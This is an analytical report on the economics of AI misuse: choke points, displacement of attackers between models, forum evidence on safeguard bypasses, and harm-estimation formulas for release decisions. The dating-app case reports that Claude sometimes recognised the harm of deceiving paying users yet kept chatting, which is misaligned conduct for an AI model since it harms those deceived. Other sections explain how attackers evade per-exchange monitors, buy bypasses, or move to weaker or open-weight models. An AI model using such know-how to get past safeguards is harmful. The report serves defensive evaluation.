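In the second, more selective case, the registrar eNom agreed in September 2010 to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Over the next four months, eNom disabled 825 of the 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains registered through it. That was 67% of eNom's share, but only about 6% of the 14,286 pharmacy domains in the study. RX-Promotion moved 100 of its domains to another registrar before eNom could disable them. Registrars also have to act quickly, because an earlier study of Storm found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average.

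PayPal accounts were harder to replace. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 23 booters that took PayPal payments. The researchers watched them for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. After the reports began, the average account's lifespan fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. The share of time that booters couldn't take PayPal payments rose from 20% to 63%, and seven of the 23 closed.

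Most of the others added bitcoin or another way to pay. They also kept opening PayPal accounts, even though PayPal froze the money in each one it caught, so bitcoin was presumably a poor substitute for customers buying a subscription for a few dollars. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure revenue or the number of attacks. Some operators blamed PayPal for their closure, but nobody knows how many of the seven would have closed anyway. More people know how to use cryptocurrency now than in 2014, so the same measure might do less damage today.

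The same study found that all 15 booters the researchers tested relied on Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack. This made Cloudflare look like an even better choke point. The researchers complained to Cloudflare in June 2014 but had received no answer by the time they wrote up their results. An evaluator should count a supplier as a choke point only if it is willing to act or someone can force it to.

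### A network of dating apps

Anthropic describes a case from April 2026 in which almost everything that mattered lay outside the model. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. It advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and had to buy coins for more.

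Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, or up to 94 per person. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange revealed that the user was paying or that the studio had promised a human. In a few of the cases Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued the conversation. A monitor that judges one exchange at a time would therefore have a very low detection rate here, and a stricter one would mostly block honest companion apps.

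The studio's value chain looked like this:

| Resource | Supplier | Difficulty of replacing it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude accounts | Chinese reseller networks and the studio's own employees | Low | Anthropic |
| Models for images and suggested replies | Other AI providers | Low | Those providers |
| A way to reach phone users | Apple's and Google's app stores | Low for one app, high for all of them | Apple and Google |
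| Live video calls and social media follows | Gig workers who joined by invitation | Moderate | No single company |
| Servers | Google Cloud | Low | Google |
| Customers' payments | Outside payment processors | High, unless the studio has spare accounts | Processors, banks and card networks |

The difficulty ratings are judgments based on the studies of spam and booters, because Anthropic doesn't report what the studio paid for anything or how much it earned. Suppose it made $3,000 a day in profit, spread evenly over 20 apps. With invented costs for each replacement, the losses might be:

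| What the studio loses | Replacement cost | Days to replace | Lost profit | Money kept by supplier | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AI accounts | $1,000 | 1 | $3,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| One app | $500 | 14 | $2,100 | $0 | $2,600 |
| All 20 apps | $10,000 | 14 | $42,000 | $0 | $52,000 |
| Its only payment account | $1,000 | 14 | $42,000 | $30,000 | $73,000 |
| One of four payment accounts | $1,000 | 0 | $0 | $7,500 | $8,500 |

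Removing apps one at a time would hardly hurt the studio, but removing all of them at once would cost it more than two weeks' profit. The app stores would first have to realize that the same studio made all the apps. The studio had designed the apps to make that hard, so it presumably knew this was a weakness.

Anthropic could help because it had seen that many of the apps' conversations came from related accounts. It banned the accounts, gave Apple and Google the publisher names and details of how the apps got through review, and shared findings with the other AI providers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the app stores removed the apps or whether the studio came back, so the case shows how to find possible choke points but not how well they work.

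The payment account could be the best target, but an investigator would have to find it first. Levchenko's method would work here too. The investigator would install each app, buy some coins and see which merchant account takes the money. If several apps share an account, closing it would stop payments to all of them.

Someone also has to complain. Counterfeit pharmacies had annoyed large companies with lawyers, whereas the dating apps mostly harmed individuals, many of whom may not know they were talking to a machine. Those who do find out can dispute the charge with their bank. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Trust Your Payment* describes codes that label each disputed payment by type of scam, including romance scams. If customers of five apps dispute payments to one merchant, the shared code could help the bank see the pattern.

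The gig workers are a less obvious weakness. They made the video calls that Claude couldn't, and those calls persuaded suspicious users that the apps were real. No company could have cut off the supply of workers, but an investigator could have applied for the job and learned a lot about the business.

### Comparing today's candidates

Different attackers depend on different suppliers, so no choke point suits every kind of misuse. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

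| Candidate | Attackers it would hurt most | Main weakness | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on AI accounts | Those who need many accounts | False identities and resellers | High if everyone has to pass |
| Cards used to buy AI access | Small operators | Stolen and virtual cards | Low, except for people without a card |
| Merchant accounts | Anyone who sells to the public by card | Spare accounts and quick approval of new ones | Low if closures follow test purchases |
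| Phone numbers | Those with very thin margins | Verification often costs a few cents | Low |
| Cloud providers | Operations with large servers | Many competitors | Low |
| App stores | Sellers of fraudulent apps | New apps under other names | Moderate, through slower reviews |
| Advertising networks | Schemes that need a steady supply of new victims | The network earns money from the ads | Moderate |
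| Cryptocurrency cash-out | Large scams and money launderers | New marketplaces and currencies | Low if authorities freeze specific wallets |

Payment cards appear twice because an attacker uses them both to spend money and to collect it. He can pay an AI provider with any card that works, even a stolen or virtual one, so he loses little if the provider blocks it. To collect card payments from other people, he needs a bank that trusts him enough to give him a merchant account, and he may lose his whole income if the bank closes it.

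However, merchant accounts have probably become easier to get since 2010. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering* (2023) warns that payment companies now open accounts faster and ask for less information up front. LegitScript sells checks on merchants, so it has a reason to stress the danger. *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, from the card industry newsletter Nilson Report, also says that fraudulent merchants have become a bigger problem in recent years. If a new account now takes one day instead of 14, the studio in the example would lose $34,000 rather than $73,000 when its only account closed. An evaluator should measure the current delay instead of relying on the five days that Levchenko and colleagues found.

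Advertising networks could be a choke point for an operation like the dating apps, which constantly needs new users. Anthropic doesn't say how the studio found them. If the studio bought ads, the advertising network could check whether the same customer was paying to promote apps that claimed to be unrelated.

A laboratory that copies a model doesn't need app stores or merchant accounts, because it wants the model's answers themselves. The closest thing to a choke point in its value chain is the reseller network. Shutting down a network that several laboratories share might disrupt all their campaigns at once, but Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts, which suggests that resellers are not yet scarce.

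### Closing the scammers' marketplaces

Many scammers collect cryptocurrency and then need someone to turn it into money they can spend. Chinese-language "guarantee" marketplaces on Telegram connect them with money launderers, sellers of stolen data and other suppliers. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, so the two can do business without trusting each other. Buyers pay in Tether's USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

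In 2025, Telegram banned the two largest guarantee marketplaces, Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee. Huione had prepared for this. It had bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Lawfare adds that Huione had launched its own dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, which it claimed nobody could freeze.

Sellers moved to Tudou at once. The tracing company Elliptic, cited in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*, found that payments into Huione fell almost to zero while Tudou grew to match Huione's former volume. But *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, from the competing firm TRM Labs, reports that Huione's volume after the ban was half its 2024 peak, and that Xinbi's daily inflows rose by 90% as it returned to Telegram. The firms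 may have assigned the shared wallets differently, but they agree that the trade survived. According to Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*, which quotes a Wired article on Elliptic's research, Tudou and Xinbi together later handled close to $2 billion a month, and the whole trade was larger than before the bans.

Tudou appeared to shut down in January 2026. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that Xinbi had recovered and grown, and that Telegram was no longer acting against these marketplaces. Sellers therefore did not need to find another messaging service.

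The US government sanctioned Xinbi in September 2026, six months after Britain did. It also obtained a warrant to seize the marketplace's Telegram channels and took $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi's main channel was gone on the day of the announcement, so the marketplace had lost its usual meeting place, but a seller can leave one channel and open another.

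The damage to Xinbi depends on how the seizure compares with its earnings, not its turnover, because most of the $24 billion it had processed since 2022 belonged to its customers. The $52.8 million seized is only about 0.2% of that turnover. But if Xinbi had kept 1% in fees (an invented figure), it would have earned $240 million, and the seizure would be more than a fifth of that, provided the wallets held Xinbi's own money.

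A commentary at RUSI, a British security institute, argues that closing one marketplace after another is futile while Telegram hosts them and Tether provides the means of payment. The evidence from 2025 largely supports this. An evaluator who mapped only the marketplaces would have called Huione a choke point because of its size, yet its sellers moved elsewhere almost immediately. Telegram and Tether look much harder to replace, but nobody has tested this by making both refuse the trade for a long period.

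### Suppliers that profit from abuse

A supplier that could stop an attacker may prefer to keep him as a customer. Liu and colleagues point out that registrars want to avoid bad publicity but also earn money from every domain they sell. Banks and payment companies can earn much more. In the market that McCoy and colleagues studied, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales for card processing, while a risky merchant might pay 10% or more. On $1 million in sales, the risky merchant would pay at least $80,000 more in fees.

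Becker's reasoning applies to the bank as well as the criminal. If the bank sees a 10% chance of a fine, the fine has to exceed $800,000 to outweigh the extra $80,000, leaving aside any refunds the bank has to cover. Frequent complaints make a fine more likely, so a smaller one can deter the bank. Visa also increased its fines in 2011 and raised them further for repeat violations, which helps explain why banks responded to the software manufacturer's campaign.

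The card networks haven't always used this power. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* describes a customer of a company called MOBE who lost her life savings within nine months. Before her first purchase, six banks on four continents had flagged hundreds of MOBE's transactions as allegedly fraudulent, and Mastercard knew this. Visa knew that angry customers were demanding refunds. The networks were the only suppliers MOBE couldn't easily replace, but both kept carrying its payments as it moved to new banks, so each bank's decision to drop it achieved little.

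AI providers have a similar conflict of interest, since an abusive customer who pays with his own money adds to their revenue. An evaluator should ask how quickly a supplier acted on past complaints and what it loses by ignoring them. If it loses nothing, the evaluator shouldn't assume that it will help.

### What identity checks cost honest users

An identity check can make accounts much more expensive for attackers, but only if the provider can tell real customers from people using borrowed or invented identities. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic now argues that it can offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely only if it vets users first.

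A check burdens honest people whether or not it works. China's 2009 rules let only registered businesses obtain a .cn domain, according to eWeek's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies*, and critics called this an attack on personal freedom. Liu and colleagues' data show that the spammers moved elsewhere, although researchers quoted in the eWeek article believed the rules had forced many attackers offline. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* later reported that a third of the different domains in one company's spam were Russian. Ordinary Chinese users lost access to .cn domains, and the world's spam did not fall.

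The pharmacy affiliate whose customers completed only 10% of their orders gives some idea of how strongly people can object to showing identification. An AI provider would probably lose far fewer customers, because people buying drugs without a prescription have unusual reasons for privacy, but even a small loss can be expensive. Suppose 100,000 honest people sign up each month, 2% of them leave rather than show identification, and each would have brought in $50. The check costs the provider $100,000 a month. If it raises the price of an account from $2 to $20, attackers who open 5,000 accounts a month pay an extra $90,000.

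The provider may still benefit overall, because the higher account price lowers the break-even detection rate from 71% to 20% for an attacker with a $5 margin. It can also check fewer people. If it asks for identification only from the 5% of honest customers whose use looks most like abuse, and 2% of those leave, it loses $5,000 a month instead of $100,000. But attackers' costs also fall if some of their accounts escape the check, so the evaluator has to measure how many do.

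## Telling deterrence from displacement

When a provider makes accounts more expensive or catches more abuse, some attackers leave. They may give up or carry on with another company's model, and the provider's own records look much the same either way.

A profit-seeking attacker doesn't wait until his profit reaches zero. He leaves once his next best option pays more. With a margin of m per request and an account price of a, an attacker who sends n requests a day and could make B dollars a day elsewhere leaves when the detection rate rises above

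(m − B/n)/(m + a)

The fraudster who makes $180 a day sends about 50 requests a day. He earns $5 on each request that gets through and loses a $2 account on each one that is caught. If he has no alternative, he leaves when the monitor catches 71% of his requests, which is his break-even rate. If another scheme would pay him $100 a day, he leaves at 43%. In the second case, a monitor that catches half of his requests will drive him away, but he will go on defrauding people by other means.

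The displaced attacker will earn $80 a day less than he used to. An attacker with worse alternatives may decide that an ordinary job pays better.

### Counting the abuse that moves

To find out how much abuse a monitor has prevented, an evaluator has to look beyond the model it protects:

net reduction = fall here − rise elsewhere

Suppose a provider introduces a new monitor, and other companies share their figures. The weekly numbers of abusive requests might be:

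| | Before | After | Expected without the new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the new monitor | 10,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Other models | 5,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Comparison group | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A before-and-after count shows a fall of 6,000 and a rise of 3,000, for a net reduction of 3,000. But the comparison group, similar abuse that the new monitor couldn't have affected, grew by 20%. If the rest would have grown at the same rate without the monitor, the monitor caused a fall of 8,000 and a rise of 2,000, for a net reduction of 6,000.

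The rise elsewhere was a quarter of the fall here, which criminologists would write as a weighted displacement quotient of −0.25. According to *Appendix C* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police, a value below −1 means displacement erased the whole gain.

Displacement is less common in ordinary crime than many people assume. The guide's chapter *The Evidence on Displacement* summarizes a review of 102 crime prevention studies, which found displacement in 26% of 572 checks for it. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the prevention measure didn't target, perhaps because offenders overestimated its reach.

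These figures are probably too low for AI misuse. According to the guide, offenders who want money are more likely than others to look for new targets, and most offenders stay close to the places and methods they know. A burglar who moves to another town has to learn its streets, but someone who uses an AI model through a program can often switch to another model by changing a few settings. Displacement can also go unnoticed, as in the guide's example of an offender who takes up internet fraud.

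### How Zhipu gave up on Fable

The clearest reported case of displacement between AI models involves Zhipu, one of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. It turned public data on software flaws into practice hacking problems and tried to use Anthropic's Fable model. Fable has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other generally available models, and they interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on Fable.

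Zhipu's employees then switched to another American company's leading model and to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu collected solutions from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

An evaluation of Fable alone would have counted this as a success, but Anthropic as a whole did less well because some of the work moved to another of its models. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Zhipu sent to each model before and after the switch, or whether the replacement data was worse, so outsiders can't calculate the net reduction. The account also presents Fable's safeguards favorably. But it includes the attacker's reason for moving, which is stronger evidence of displacement than a fall in requests to one model and a rise in requests to another.

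When Fable 5 came out, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by the South China Morning Post thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their work. That seems to have been roughly right for Zhipu, but Zhipu had other models to choose from.

Anthropic found similar behavior in biology. A platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude began sending more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. In a separate case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with only the weakest Claude models, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards greatly reduced what the researcher could get from each message, but an evaluator who counted only messages would conclude that they had achieved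 nothing. Where possible, evaluators should therefore weight displaced abuse by the harm it can do.

Some attackers use several models from the start, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. If one provider bans such an attacker and his activity grows elsewhere, part of that growth might have happened without the ban.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. The developer can't monitor or ban people who use these copies. People have modified thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). For an attacker who runs his own copy, the detection rate and the account price are both zero.

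An adversary who switches to DeepSeek has to accept a somewhat weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models. Its V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. However, if he buys access from DeepSeek, he still has an account that DeepSeek can close. To avoid monitoring altogether, he has to pay for hardware and keep the model running himself.

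In a rough calculation, these costs decide whether the fraudster switches models. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* gives a price of about $36 for eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At that rate, renting a server with eight H100s for an hour a day would cost him $36 a day. If he sent the same 50 requests and each earned $5, he would make $214 a day, compared with $180 on the monitored model. He would therefore switch if the weaker model's output earned him at least about 86% as much. But if the server also needed half an hour of skilled work a day, at $100 an hour, he would make only $164 and stay on the monitored model, even if the two models were equally good.

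Some attackers can narrow the gap in quality cheaply. Wei and colleagues at Princeton found that about $36 of computing could raise an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, while a scammer gets slower and less reliable feedback from victims.

Sellers of criminal AI services could spread the cost of a server across many customers, but some still depend on commercial models. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on them. If open-weight models had served its customers as well, the seller would have had little reason to use commercial models and risk losing access.

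The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the greater concern. Strong monitors on commercial models may therefore stop many amateurs but lead professionals to go elsewhere.

Even then, a delay can be useful if defenders have time to prepare and use it. If they don't, a few months' lead over open-weight models is worth little. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this as a race between defenders and attackers. In one of its examples, defenders take an average of two years to put a protection in place, while attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute for the model they can't use. The defenders have only an 11% chance of finishing first within a year.

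### What the forums show

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence of how ordinary criminals and would-be criminals respond to safeguards. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They collected every thread that contained an AI-related word or product name, which gave them 808,526 threads, and then removed those from before ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895.

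Two researchers read 3,202 of these threads. They took 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across computer-identified topics. A language model chose the rest as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. About a fifth of its choices were irrelevant, and its more detailed labels were almost always wrong. The threads it chose also made AI-assisted coding look much more common than it was, which the researchers could tell only from the random samples. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions for context.

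Early in the period, sellers often advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. Forum users asked for free access and speculated about what these products might do, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the products had helped newcomers write working tools. The apparent developers of one product withdrew it and admitted it was just "an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Interest moved to bypasses of mainstream models. After late 2024, users complained that these were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. The fraudster in the earlier example, who made $180 a day, would earn $1,260 in a week, less than the $2,000 his bypass cost. Many users said DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than American models. Others turned to open models on their own machines, where an old bypass keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these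 models slower and less useful, and running them took powerful hardware.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to keep novices from using AI for crime on a large scale, although they don't stop motivated attackers. The complaints are evidence of that friction, but they are weaker evidence about crime as a whole, because a beginner who can't get a chatbot to write malware can often download a ready-made script and may still attack someone without AI. The reported lifetimes of bypasses also come from people who discussed them openly, and someone who keeps a good one secret may be able to use it for much longer.

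The researchers later extended the study to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. Starting in January, many forum users had adopted Claude for coding, mostly for ordinary programming. Newcomers still struggled to produce anything useful. Bypasses were still a major concern and had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that safeguards were working fairly well. More sellers were offering fake access to Claude. Users often announced they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

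The forums are open to anyone, so the study can't show what closed groups or large gangs do. Successful criminals may also keep quiet, but Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed the trade, somebody would be selling tools or lessons based on it, as happened with earlier methods. That makes a hidden boom among small operators less likely, but a closed group that uses its own tools has no need to sell them.

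### Reports of rapid growth

Other sources are more alarming. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, the security company Halcyon searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. It found 38 posts mentioning AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. The increase roughly coincided with the forum users' move to Claude. But Halcyon is a security vendor, and it counted posts rather than sales or attacks.

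*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines how attackers used Claude, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

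Most of the accounts (560) had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but these had some of the highest scores. Over the year, attackers used Claude more after breaking in and less for phishing.

These accounts are a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about their activities to classify them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Even with the same mix of attackers, the share of high-scoring accounts would have risen from 33% to 56% if they had become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to the others. The authors think attackers' behavior also changed, because more of them asked for help inside networks they had already entered.

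The fall in phishing is just as hard to interpret. Weaker models can write a convincing message, so some phishers may have moved to cheaper or less protected models. They may instead have quit, or Anthropic may have documented more accounts of other kinds.

Both studies can be right, since forum novices may gain little from AI while more capable attackers use it for increasingly serious work. Anthropic's sample includes only people who got far enough with Claude to leave a detailed record, so it can't show how many others tried and gave up. The forum study includes many who gave up but probably misses the most capable attackers. Neither study measured total abuse before and after a change in safeguards, so neither can distinguish deterrence from displacement.

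### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator can get closer to an answer by choosing measures that would change differently in the two cases:

| Measure | If attackers quit | If attackers move elsewhere | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban counts | Fall here without a rise elsewhere | Fall here and rise at other providers | A change in how much abuse each monitor catches |
| Black-market prices | Services made with AI become more expensive | Those services cost about the same | Asking prices that nobody pays |
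| Bypass lifetimes | Short on every suitable model | Short here, long on another model | Secret bypasses |
| Seller complaints | Sellers close or look for other work | Sellers recommend another model | Silence from those who are doing well |
| Victim losses | Fall in total | Stay about the same in total | Late reports and unrelated causes |

Ban counts are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. If a provider bans 1,000 accounts one month and 500 the next, half of the attackers may have left, or the monitor may have caught half as many. Ban counts are more useful when several providers share them and the evaluator checks each monitor with the same test traffic.

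Prices can show whether attackers have a good substitute for the protected model. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for services that safeguards are supposed to prevent. In 2023, one forum seller offered fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. If the price rose to $3 after a provider improved its safeguards, sellers would probably be having trouble finding another model. If it stayed at $1, they would probably have found one. The evaluator should track the price of the pictures rather than the price of access to the protected model, because access could become much more expensive even if every seller had already switched to another model.

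How long bypasses last mostly depends on how quickly the provider fixes them. Comparing their lifetimes across models is more informative. If bypasses last a week on one model and six months on another of similar quality, attackers have an obvious alternative. Evaluators can then use sellers' complaints to tell whether attackers switched. The forum users who complained about mainstream models and praised DeepSeek's lighter safeguards were describing displacement, at least as an option.

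Victim losses come closest to what the public cares about, but even a large success can be hard to see in them. If misuse of one model accounts for 2% of a country's fraud losses, stopping all of it would reduce the total by at most 2%, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. Losses from one narrow type of scam would be more informative. The best measures are probably those losses and the price of the criminal service behind the scam, because neither depends on knowing which model the attacker used.

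All of these measures need a comparison group. *Assessing Displacement*, another chapter of the police guide, recommends measuring three places before and after the change: where the new defense applies, where offenders are likely to go, and somewhere similar that neither the defense nor the displaced offenders could affect. The second place shouldn't be too large. An extra 2,000 abusive requests would stand out on a model that normally receives 5,000 a week but not on one that receives a million.

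If a provider tests a new monitor on a random half of its accounts and compares them with the other half, it can overstate deterrence because attackers can move between the halves. Suppose each half starts with 1,000 attackers, and 300 of those who face the new monitor reopen accounts in the comparison half. The provider then counts 700 attackers in one half and 1,300 in the other, and concludes that the monitor reduced abuse by 46%, although no attackers have left. The provider would do better to introduce the monitor for one type of abuse at a time, because a romance scammer is less likely to switch to writing malware than to open another account.

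If other companies won't share data, the evaluator can run a small version of the experiment with red teams. Each team gets a budget and a choice of several monitored models, an open-weight model on rented hardware, or no AI at all. Once the teams have settled on a method, the provider strengthens one monitor. The evaluator records which teams quit, what the others switch to, and how much profit they lose by switching.

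## Combining the estimates into a judgement of risk

The profit equation predicts whether an attacker will stay in business. A provider deciding whether to release a model also has to estimate how much harm the remaining attackers would do and judge whether that much is acceptable. Published methods for estimating this harm can use most of the quantities an evaluator has already measured.

### From time spent to expected harm

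A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do harm from those that rely on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case that relies on safeguards. Its assumed adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

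The developer gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests and records how many each member has fulfilled after a given amount of work. Constant bans would take up too much of the team's time, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells members when an account would have been banned, and adds the time needed to replace it to that member's total. A separate team measures how long a replacement takes. Red-teamers earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

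The results go into a formula for annual harm. In slightly changed notation, it is

N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many days people are willing to spend. An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day needs r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards he needs r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time the red team measured. By then, some attackers will have given up.

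Suppose that 100 people a year make an attempt, that anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and that a success does $10 million in damage:

| | Days of work needed | People willing to do it | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 3 | 0.3 | $3 million |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 20 | 2 | $20 million |
| Model with safeguards | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | $5 million |

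The model adds $17 million a year without safeguards and $2 million with them. If the developer's limit is $5 million, it can release the model only with the safeguards.

A profit-seeking attacker's expected revenue determines how long he is willing to work. The fraudster who would pay at most $5,400 for a bypass can afford 54 hours at $100 an hour, so the red team's budget calculation can supply f(t). Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of independent attempts, which suits lone novices better than criminals, because more criminals will try to make money from a bypass if it becomes cheap.

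In Clymer and colleagues' argument, the developer fixes any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, a bypass that suddenly defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, because novices still had months of work ahead of them. Fraud, however, can make money from the first day. The fraudster who bought a bypass for $2,000 would have made a $3,400 profit by the end of the month, so the provider would need a much shorter deadline for fixing the weakness he exploits. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when harm comes quickly or takes only a few requests.

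One of their safeguards would also help against criminals. The developer buys bypasses on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. It can then fix the weakness, and it also learns a price for F.

### Counting attackers, attempts and damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the AI risk group SaferAI, estimated annual harm as

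attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each starts with an estimate of the harm without AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking exercises. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers.

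AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine risk models. No single factor was the main cause in every model, so an evaluator who measures only the chance of success could miss much of the increase. The sizes of the increases are much less certain. For the ransomware model, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the increases the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and AI has improved a great deal since October 2025.

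They also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, with no monitor in the way. They suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets access, much as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did for one step of an attack. That is reasonable for a monitor that either stops someone or doesn't, but a monitor that makes misuse expensive can change several factors at once.

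Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $10,000 in damage. The harm is then $10 million a year. A new monitor drives away 300 attackers, cuts the others to 15 attempts each and lowers their success rate to 4%, which reduces the harm to $4.2 million. If half of those who left carry on as before with another model, they add $1.5 million, bringing the total to $5.7 million. If bans have already reduced the number of attempts, the success rate should cover only the attempts that attackers still make, so that the evaluator doesn't count the effect of the bans twice.

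Multiplying uncertain numbers also widens the range. If each of the four factors could be half or twice its middle estimate, the product could be anywhere from a sixteenth to 16 times its middle estimate. But the four estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. If their errors are unrelated and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, a 90% range for the product runs from roughly a quarter to four times the middle estimate. Murray and colleagues account for this by having a computer repeatedly draw random values for every factor.

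Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a term for exposure, which is the harm under restricted access as a share of the harm under public access. They calculate from their own rough estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year, before counting any help that AI gives defenders. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% to reduce this to $1 billion a year.

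A monitor doesn't necessarily have to catch 98.5% of requests. Nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware. Where those attacks have thin margins, catching a few percent of requests could end most of them. Anterola and colleagues say that an audit needs measurements of how often attackers get past monitors and identity checks, which a red team can supply.

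Nobody can check such an estimate against total losses. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would raise that total by 0.2%, which is far too little to detect. A limit on how much a model reduces attackers' costs is easier to test. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. An evaluator could test this by pricing the same attack with and without the model.

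### A monitor that catches 3% of requests

Suppose that a monitor catches 3% of abusive requests and the provider closes the account each time. The average account makes about 32 uncaught requests, so it has to cost more than about 32 times the margin per request to remove the profit. With invented ranges for two kinds of attacker, the results are:

| | Bulk operation | Targeted fraud |
|---|---|---|
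| Margin per request (m) | $0.01 to $0.05 | $2 to $10 |
| Account price (a) | $1 to $5 | $1 to $5 |
| Break-even detection rate (q*) | 0.2% to 4.8% | 29% to 91% |
| Profit per account, attacker's worst case | −$4.68 | $60 |
| Profit per account, attacker's best case | $0.62 | $322 |

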